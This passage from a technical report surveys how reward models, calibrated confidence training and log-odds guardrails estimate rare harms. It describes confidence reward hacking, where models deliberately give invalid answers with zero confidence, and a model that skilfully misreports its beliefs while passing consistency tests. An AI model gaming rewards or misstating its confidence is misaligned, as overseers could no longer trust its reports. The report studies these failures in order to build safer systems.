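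Researchers call a component that estimates such risks a *safety critic*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains one to estimate the probability that each of an agent's possible manoeuvres will lead to a safety violation. On a simulated map where the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, a school, a critic that learned during the task reduced total violations by 87% and 83% relative to two baselines. A critic trained in advance almost eliminated them. Other safety critics do not estimate probabilities. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) outputs a number whose sign indicates whether the system will probably stay safe over a given horizon.

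### Learning the distribution of returns

*Distributional reinforcement learning* predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two main approaches. One learns a histogram, with a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. The other learns K quantiles, at levels 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2K), using the pinball loss. Here is what each would ideally learn about actions A and B with a histogram of 51 values from 0 to 1,000, or with 200 quantiles:

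| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10% chance of 1 | 0.01% chance of 1,000 |
| Histogram | 0.5% chance of 20 | 0.01% chance of 1,000 |
| Quantiles | 10% chance of 1 | No harm |

The histogram has no value between 0 and 20, so it splits the probability of a cost of 1 between those two values. This preserves the mean but exaggerates the spread. The highest of the 200 quantiles is at the 99.75% level, where the cost of B is still 0, so the quantile method estimates the mean as 0. With 5,001 quantiles, the highest would be 1,000 and the estimated mean would be 0.2, twice the true value. Rowland and colleagues give an example with five states in which both methods get the means wrong and select the worse action.

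Learning more quantiles also takes more data. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, when a table stores separate estimates for each state, the error from limited training is roughly proportional to √(m/T) for m quantiles and T updates. Going from 200 to 5,000 quantiles would therefore take about 25 times as many updates for the same guarantee.

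### What bootstrapping can learn exactly

Quantiles learned from bootstrapped targets can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be X or Y, and the 99% quantile of cost is 0 at X and 100 at Y. If X is harmless and a cost of 100 has probability 1.5% at Y, the overall probability is 0.75%, so the 99% quantile before the move is 0. If that cost also has probability 0.9% at X, the overall probability is 1.2%, so the quantile before the move is 100. The quantiles at X and Y are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only them can be right in both. Rowland and colleagues give a similar counterexample for any number of quantiles.

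They call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if its values at one state can always be calculated from the immediate costs and its values at the next states. The mean and the mean square of the return Z form such a set, because

E[(c + γZ)²] = c² + 2cγE[Z] + γ²E[Z²].

The probability that the return is at least t behaves differently, because after a cost of c it depends on the probability that Z is at least (t − c)/γ, a different threshold. Rowland and colleagues prove that, among finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(Z)], only those equivalent to the moments E[Z], E[Z²], ..., E[Zᵐ] for some m are Bellman closed. So bootstrapping can learn the variance exactly, but generally not the probability that total cost exceeds a limit. It can learn the probability of ever reaching a harmful state, because that is the mean of a different return.

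The average error across quantiles shrinks as their number grows, but the guaranteed bound on it can be very loose. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, returns are between −100 and 100, yet the bound with 200 quantiles is 302. Rowland and colleagues note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

Without discounting, bootstrapping can also learn E[exp(λZ)] exactly, because exp(λ(c + Z)) is exp(λc) times exp(λZ). The *exponential utility*, (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], converts this back into units of cost. At λ = 0.01, it is 0.10 for action A and 116 for action B, but at λ = 0.001 it is 0.10 and 0.17, so how clearly it separates the two actions depends heavily on the developer's choice of λ. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that the mean and exponential utilities are the only measures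 that an agent can optimise exactly by this kind of step-by-step calculation.

Expected shortfall, the average over a given worst fraction of cases, has to be approximated. Marthe and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Under that bound, a 100-step task with costs between 0 and 1 per step would need 500,000 quantiles to guarantee an estimate within 1 of the true expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases. In their test, the errors were smaller than the bound but grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts.

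*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the result of Rowland and colleagues to statistics that are not of the form E[h(Z)]. It proves that adding any finite number of other statistics cannot make quantiles Bellman closed. The worst possible return is Bellman closed, because it depends only on the immediate costs and the worst returns of the possible next states. But a learning agent sees only a sample of those states and may miss the dangerous one, so it has no unbiased estimate of the worst case. In the discounted setting, only sets of statistics equivalent to moments are both Bellman closed and possible to estimate from samples without bias.

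A developer can get around these limits by including the cost so far in the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this running total "stock" and describes how researchers have used it to optimise measures of risk. If costs are never negative, the state then shows whether the total has reached 100, and the 0/1 signal recovers the probability that it ever will. But the system also has to learn how the risk varies with the running total.

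### Reward models trained on ratings or choices

Language models often learn from a *reward model*, which scores a response to a prompt. If people have rated responses on a scale and the developer trains with squared error, the ideal score is the mean rating. More often, people choose the better of two responses, and the developer fits the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing a over b is

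1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices favour the higher-scoring response. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so no particular score means "harmless".

Choices also don't record how much worse one response is than another. Suppose people compare single runs of action B with an action that always causes 0.01 units of harm. B is better 99.99% of the time, so its fitted score is higher by ln 9,999, or about 9.2, even though its mean harm is ten times as large. The difference would be the same if B caused a billion units of harm in the other 0.01% of runs.

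Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. A model trained on ratings with squared error still recovers the mean over the hidden context, but a model trained on choices ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives.

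Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the rest, its mean value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of users choose the response without it, so that response gets the higher score. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the ranking by score matches the ranking by mean value if opinions vary in the same way for every response, but opinions are unlikely to vary this way when only some responses carry a risk of serious harm.

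A reward model can estimate a probability if its labels record whether something happened. Process reward models, which score partial solutions to mathematics problems, can estimate the probability that a solution will succeed. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) predicts quantiles of that probability.

### Reward models that show disagreement

A mean rating can hide a split among raters, and training on choices also hides disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller difference in scores, which two nearly identical responses would also produce.

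In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found such splits in much of the data. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has several ratings per response, 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart on the 0–4 scale, and 24% had both low and high ratings. People agreed more about harm. In another dataset, MultiPref, annotators were fully consistent on 87% of harmlessness comparisons.

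Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a distribution of scores. In half of the training data, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the models did not know which criterion applied. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response:

| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
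|---|---|---|
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Histogram, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the ranking used a low quantile, which penalises responses that score well on one criterion and badly on the other. That quantile summarises conflicting judgements, so we can't tell from it whether a response has a 1% chance of causing harm.

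Choices alone do not determine such distributions. If scores follow normal curves, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes/no labels per response are enough to determine the curves, if the labels record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the probability of exceeding 0 is 84% and the probability of exceeding 1 is 50%, the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. But the curve's tail then comes from the assumption that the curve is normal. A normal curve with the mean and variance of action B would put a cost of 1,000 about 100 standard deviations above the mean, making it practically impossible.

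Wang and colleagues predict the distribution of human ratings without assuming its shape. Their model turns random noise into a score, and repeating this produces a sample from the predicted distribution. For helpfulness, its predictions were on average 0.80 points from the distribution of human ratings, compared with 1.03 for a single predicted score. For correctness, using the dataset's overall distribution for every response came slightly closer than the model did on two of three measures. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models underestimated the variance of ratings for the most disputed items.

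The predicted spread has so far been more useful for deciding when to abstain than for ranking responses. When the model of Wang and colleagues picked the least harmful of three responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean raised its score only from 62.5 to 62.8. Skipping the 30% of harmlessness cases where it was least certain raised its score from 61.2 to 68.2. The model normally draws 32 samples, and 72% of the time none of them would come from the worst 1% of its predicted distribution.

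On general benchmarks, the model averaged 66.2. The quantile approach of *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) averaged 64.1, and a single-score model trained on the same data averaged 62.3. But the best single-score model of similar size, which was trained on different data, averaged 76.9.

### Limiting average or tail costs

Safe RLHF, a method for training language models with human feedback, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the method maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. A limit on expected cost cannot allow action A and rule out action B, but a limit of 5 on the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases would do so. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes this kind of limit for the total cost of an agent's actions. *Risk-Conditioned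 Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses training language models in a similar way, by maximising the average reward over the worst fraction of responses.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the quantiles of a model's costs with those of the original model. Training must reduce these quantiles by a set total amount, and a developer can give high quantiles more weight. The total counts only improvements, so some quantiles can get worse. With all the weight on the upper tail, the trained model had lower costs in that tail than the Safe RLHF model but a higher average cost. The cost model classed 97% of the trained model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before either kind of training.

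However, training had used the same cost model. In comparisons by a different language model on new harmful prompts, the tail-weighted model's responses were rated less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Both percentages varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the difference is little evidence of an improvement. The cost model had also learned from pairwise choices, so a very high cost means that people would almost always pick that response as the more harmful of two, not that it would do the most damage.

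## Training language models to state their confidence

A developer can also ask a language model how likely a harm is. The model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, such as "yes" or "no", and it can state a probability in words, such as "about 2%". These probabilities can disagree because different training signals shape them.

Pretraining applies log loss to the model's probabilities for the next token in a large collection of text. Log loss is strictly proper, so the ideal probability for each token is how often it follows the preceding words in such text. If people write about accidents more often than about uneventful days, the model will give too high a probability to "yes" as the answer to "Did it cause harm?" A stated probability is also text, so an ideal pretrained model would write "2%" as often as people write it in that context. The loss doesn't compare the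 2% with how often harm follows. Reinforcement learning can make that comparison, but only if the reward depends on the stated number.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer. An ideal model asked whether an action will cause harm would answer "no" for both A and B, although A causes harm 10% of the time. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, so even a wild guess is better. The stated confidence does not affect the reward, so "no, and I'm 50% sure" gets the same reward as "no, and I'm certain".

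This reward also stops the token probabilities from measuring uncertainty. If the model chooses option a with probability qₐ, and that option is correct with probability pₐ, the expected reward is Σ pₐqₐ. This is largest when the model always chooses the option most likely to be correct. For action A, training would therefore move the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.

A small change to the reward prevents this. Let cₐ be 1 if the chosen option is correct and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be cₐ − qₐ. A standard reinforcement learning update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log qₐ. Since qₐ∇log qₐ = ∇qₐ, the average update over the model's random choices is

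Σ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇log qₐ = Σ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (qₐ − cₐ)².

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity and credits the observation to an open-source project by Anthony Maio. With two options, both contribute equally to the last sum, so the average update follows the gradient of the Brier score exactly. The identity holds because the update treats the reward as a fixed number. A model that maximised its average reward would report 0.3 for action A instead of 0.1.

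The method is useful when a developer observes only whether the chosen option was right. If the correct answer is known, Antunes and colleagues recommend training on the scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise. The noise would be severe for rare harms. When a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0001 and harm occurs, half of the average update comes from the one time in 10,000 that the model chooses "yes".

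### Subtracting a Brier penalty

To train the stated probability, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, then use the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

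For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This reward increases with p, so the best answer is still the most likely one. An ideal model would answer "no" with a confidence of 0.9 for action A and 0.9999 for action B.

The correctness term is essential because without it the expected reward at q = p would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, resulting in a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

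Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They then tested it on 1,000 questions with all the relevant paragraphs, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

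| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

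After the model was trained on correctness alone, nearly all its stated confidences on HotpotQA were above 0.9. On the other datasets, answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 were right only about 30% of the time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but the error on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, which is still large.

The classifier in the table is a second language model, trained with log loss to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. On HotpotQA, it did nearly as well as the Brier reward. When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10, and the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The main advantage of the Brier reward on these problems is that it needs only one model.

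Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics training on three models and found a larger loss of accuracy. Compared with the correctness reward, the Brier version reduced accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% on Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration improved on all three. Accuracy should not fall in the ideal limit, but the formula above suggests that it might in practice because the incentive to improve on hard questions is weaker. When the stated confidence is honest, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under the correctness reward.

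Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state a confidence in its reasoning, r, alongside its confidence in the answer, q. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward when the answer is correct and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The method recovered part of the lost accuracy and further reduced calibration error. However, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the best stated confidence in the answer is 40%. The extra terms may have helped partly by lowering the confidence of models that were already overconfident.

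### When a deliberately wrong answer pays better

Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss looks attractive, because log loss is more sensitive to errors near zero. But the expected reward for an honest confidence is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0, so it beats an honest attempt whenever the model has less than a 65% chance of being right. An honest answer with a 27% chance earns about −0.31.

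A larger reward for correct answers makes the problem rarer but can't remove it. The penalty for being right with a stated confidence of q is −ln q, which grows without limit as q approaches 0. If a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1, a deliberately wrong answer would still be better than one with a chance below about 0.0001. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper penalty S(q, c) is safe when

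S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p,

where λ is the reward for a correct answer. For the Brier penalty the difference is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit.

They demonstrated the failure with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, so it was seldom confident. When trained with log loss, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, while the model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with log loss still gave genuine answers, with an accuracy of 59.5%.

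Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find this behaviour on practical datasets, and named it *confidence reward hacking*. They also tested a double Brier penalty. With an honest confidence its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on HotpotQA, on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest problems from a mathematics dataset called DeepMath:

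| Reward | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed, easy | Paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Minus Brier | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Minus twice Brier | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Minus log loss | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Minus 0.19 × log loss | 65.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

The model often answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the double Brier penalty, it did this selectively, losing a larger share of its correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones. It almost never hacked the reward on ordinary HotpotQA questions, so a developer who tested a reward only on such questions could miss the problem.

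Some developers might welcome "Unknown" as an answer to hard questions. They can reward it openly with a scheme that Tan and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile exactly when p > t. A stated confidence q can stand for answering at every threshold t below q and abstaining at the rest. Giving the thresholds weights w(t) and adding up the rewards gives

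- ∫ w(t) dt from 0 to q for a correct answer, and
- −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to q for a wrong one.

The Brier reward of Damani and colleagues has the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t). Tan and colleagues consider rewards that give a correct answer at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near 0. They prove that every such reward that is safe from hacking has this form, up to constants.

Log loss violates that condition because it imposes an infinite penalty when an answer given a confidence of 0 is right. Tan and colleagues suggest multiplying log loss by 1/ln 202, about 0.19, and not allowing any confidence below 1/203, about 0.5%. This worked in their tests, but it prevents a model from reporting lower confidences. By the same formula, a multiplier of 1/ln 9,999, about 0.11, would permit confidences down to 0.01%.

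The condition does not limit the penalty near a confidence of 1, which matters more when the harm is rare. A model that thinks an action is almost certainly safe will answer "no harm" with a confidence near 1, leaving the remainder as the probability of harm. With equal weights, w(t) = 1, a correct answer given with confidence q earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). This reward is safe from hacking, yet it penalises false certainty without limit. In the tests, it led to lower accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems than the Brier reward did, 33.1% compared with 51.1%.

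The model can hack the reward only because it chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. If the developer chooses the event instead, for example by asking for the probability that a given action causes at least 100 units of harm, the model has no answer to get wrong on purpose. The developer can then train the stated probability with any strictly proper scoring rule, including log loss, without a correctness reward, as long as the model can't influence the event.

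### Testing stated probabilities against decisions

A stated probability can be well calibrated and still have little to do with how the model acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease and diabetes from patient records, and finding the causes of fever and crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

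If a model's stated probability summarises all its information about a patient, its decision should give no further information about whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a model states 30% for a large group of patients, then diagnoses the condition in half of them and rules it out in the rest. If 40% of those it diagnoses turn out to have the condition, but only 20% of those it rules out, its decisions reflect information that the 30% leaves out. The stated probability is still perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the whole group have the condition.

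All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. To measure the size of each failure, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5–6% for the other models, and for several combinations there was no clear reduction.

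Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data were also compatible with no movement in places, and Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the condition. Neither test assumes anything about how the model values different outcomes. They prove that a model passes both tests exactly when it acts like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. A model that deliberately and skilfully misreports its beliefs could still pass.

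### Testing stated probabilities against each other

Probabilities must also be consistent with one another. The chance that a patient has a condition should equal the average of the chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The language models in the clinical study usually violated this rule by more than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities did. Those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily follow the rule well.

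Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used simpler rules. They took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1. They compared Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen they recorded both the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and the probabilities it stated when asked:

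| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities were wrong in opposite directions, so a rule for blocking actions could behave quite differently depending on which it used. Jev's probabilities also depended on the wording of the question. They added up to 1.14 on average across the three labels when Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, but always to 1 when they asked which of the three applied.

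These checks don't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could run them on harms that have never happened. But passing them is only a minimum requirement because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model that gave every label a probability of 1/3 would be perfectly consistent but uninformative.

### Stating very small probabilities

Such inconsistencies can be far larger than the probability of harm from an action like B. Even when Jev's answers were close to 0 or 1, where it was most consistent, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.018, which is 180 times B's probability of harm. Jev also reports probabilities to only two decimal places. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Rafe and Das that it never reported 0 in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest report is 0.01. For a million actions like B, reports of 0.01 would imply 10,000 expected harms instead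 of 100.

The probabilities that models state in text can be even coarser. Qwen's 960 stated answers took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95. Tan and colleagues describe asking for a whole number from 0 to 100. On such a scale, how a model should round 0.0001 depends on the reward. Under the Brier score the best report is 0%, the nearest permitted value. Under log loss the best report is 1%, even though it overstates the risk a hundredfold, because reporting 0% risks an infinite penalty.

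Asking for answers such as "1 in 10,000" removes the rounding, but the incentive near zero is still weak. The published calibration results provide little evidence about this range. The largest test set that Damani and colleagues used has 4,326 questions, on which an event with a probability of 0.0001 would happen less than once on average. The clinical study had 200 cases per task.

Asking for several answers does not necessarily bring out rare dangers either. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the Brier reward to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. On a dataset of medical diagnoses, lists of three contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer, though the first diagnosis on the list was right less often (43% against 55%). But the reward still favours the three most likely diagnoses. A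 condition with a probability of 0.0001 would be left off the list, however dangerous it was, so the developer has to ask about it by name.

Breaking a harm into steps, as described earlier, can also help when a model is limited to whole percentages. The model can state 1% for each of three steps even though it could not state their product. But if the true probability of each step were 1.4%, rounding each to 1% would make the product 2.7 times too low.

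When the harm is something the model itself might write, the developer can check the model's stated probability without waiting for accidents. For instance, the developer could ask the model to predict how often it gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, then use the Itakura–Saito loss to score the prediction against an importance-sampling estimate like those of Angell and colleagues. Any errors in the estimate would affect the score.

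## Blocking actions when predicted harm crosses a threshold

A guardrail blocks an action or answer when its predicted probability of harm crosses a set limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one from *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. When an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause various harms and reject it if the risk was too high.

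*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. Its predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The target is a Bayesian posterior, which reweights a prior over possible explanations of the world by how well each explanation fits a fixed dataset. The probability of harm is then the average of its probability under each explanation, using these weights. The dataset separates facts, such as measurements, from records that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor learns whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them.

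### The log-odds rule

The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities of harm, one if the system releases the answer and one if it abstains, and calculates

rise = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld).

It withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a limit the developer chooses. A negative rise counts as zero.

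LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, gives an example in its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the system doesn't answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the natural log-odds of harm by 3.7.

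When both probabilities are small, the rise in log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of their ratio. A limit of ln 10, about 2.3, therefore blocks any action that makes a rare harm at least ten times as likely. It would block an increase from one in a billion to one in ten million, but allow an increase from 20% to 50%, which only quadruples the odds.

The rule also depends on abstaining being safe. For an agent that is already driving a car, doing nothing can be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues note that such systems need a cautious default action instead.

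### What the accuracy claims cover

The 2026 paper requires a training objective that is zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but it does not prescribe a particular loss. A weighted sum of either Brier regrets or log-loss regrets would qualify, although the two penalize errors in probabilities near zero very differently.

Bengio and colleagues then define *epistemic caution*. For a tolerance ρ, the predictor fails on a query if its report q and the posterior probability p satisfy

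q < ρ/2 and p > ρ,

or the equivalent condition near 1. In other words, the predictor is confident and the posterior is not. They assume that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries with an error above some shrinking tolerance falls to zero. It follows that the share of failures also falls to zero, for every fixed ρ.

They make a similar claim about intervals. If reports are within δ of the posterior probability, and a report lies between l + δ and h − δ, then the posterior lies between l and h. A guardrail can therefore leave a margin of δ when it checks a reported probability against a limit.

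Both statements measure error as a difference between probabilities. The guardrail's decision depends on a ratio.

### A hundredfold rise that disappears

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.000001 if the system abstains and 0.0001 if it acts. Acting raises the log-odds of harm by about 4.6 (ln 100), so a guardrail with a limit of ln 10 should block the action. But a predictor that is always within 0.0001 of the posterior could predict 0.000001 in both cases, because that is only 0.000099 too low for acting. The predicted rise would then be zero, and the guardrail would allow the action.

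This error does not violate epistemic caution at ρ = 0.01 or ρ = 0.001, because the posterior probability is below ρ. It counts as a failure only if ρ is between 0.000002 and 0.0001. The interval rule would avoid this error, but it would not be useful here, because with a margin of 0.0001, no report is low enough to establish that a probability is below 0.0001.

The mismatch arises because the log-odds of a probability p have slope 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error d in p shifts them by about d/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, an error of 0.0001 shifts the log-odds by 0.0004. For small p, the shift is about d/p, which is the relative error.

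To see how much relative accuracy the guardrail needs, suppose each report is within a factor k of the posterior probability. Each log-odds value is then off by at most about ln k, and the rise by at most 2 ln k. A guardrail with limit α is certain to block a true rise of R only if

R − 2 ln k ≥ α, or k ≤ e^((R − α)/2).

For a hundredfold rise and a tenfold limit, k can be at most √10, or about 3.2. At that accuracy, however, the guardrail might also block an action that has no effect on the risk:

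| Each report is within a factor of | Certain to block rises of at least | Certain to allow rises below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 1.5 | 23-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 2 | 40-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3.2 | 100-fold | none |

For the probability of harm when the system abstains, a factor of 1.5 allows the report to be at most 0.00000033 too low. This limit is 300 times stricter than a tolerance of 0.0001.

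Errors that scale both reports equally cancel, so a predictor that makes both probabilities ten times too low still gets the relative rise right. The two reports may share such errors in practice, since the queries differ only in whether the system acts, but accuracy in absolute terms does not guarantee this.

A developer could instead limit the increase in the probability itself. With a limit of 0.01, errors of 0.0001 would hardly matter, but the guardrail would allow the action in the example. A limit low enough to block it, such as 0.00005, would again require errors well below 0.0001.

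### More training, wider margins and abstaining

The convergence assumption covers every fixed tolerance, however small. Once errors are below 0.0000001, the predicted rise in the example must be between 91-fold and 111-fold, and the guardrail works. But the assumption puts no limit on how much training this takes. If the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 would take a million times as many steps. Training on squared error would also do little to drive this reduction, because squared error barely penalises underestimates of small probabilities.

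Convergence also describes how the predictor does on the usual mix of queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries, which could easily include a dangerous request.

They recommend conservative margins when errors may be large. Lowering the limit α is not enough, because any positive limit allows an action with a predicted rise of zero, and a limit of zero blocks everything. The margin has to be applied to the probabilities before the guardrail takes their logarithms. The guardrail can then compare the highest plausible probability of harm from acting with the lowest plausible probability from abstaining. In the example, a margin of 0.0001 would make these 0.000101 and practically zero, so the guardrail would block the action, along with every other action whose risk looked equally low, including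 harmless ones. With a margin of 0.0000001, an action that left the risk at 0.000001 would appear to multiply it by at most about 1.2 and would pass.

Widening the margin therefore lets fewer harms through but causes more unnecessary refusals. That may be acceptable for a system that answers questions about toxins, but an agent that abstains whenever a risk is too small to measure would rarely act. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future systems could estimate their own error and adjust the limit accordingly.

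To avoid infinite log-odds, the design treats probabilities below some small number ε as equal to ε. If ε were 0.0001, both probabilities in the example would count as 0.0001, and the design would miss the rise even with a perfect predictor. The developer therefore has to set ε well below the lowest probability that matters.

### The safety theorem and honest mistakes

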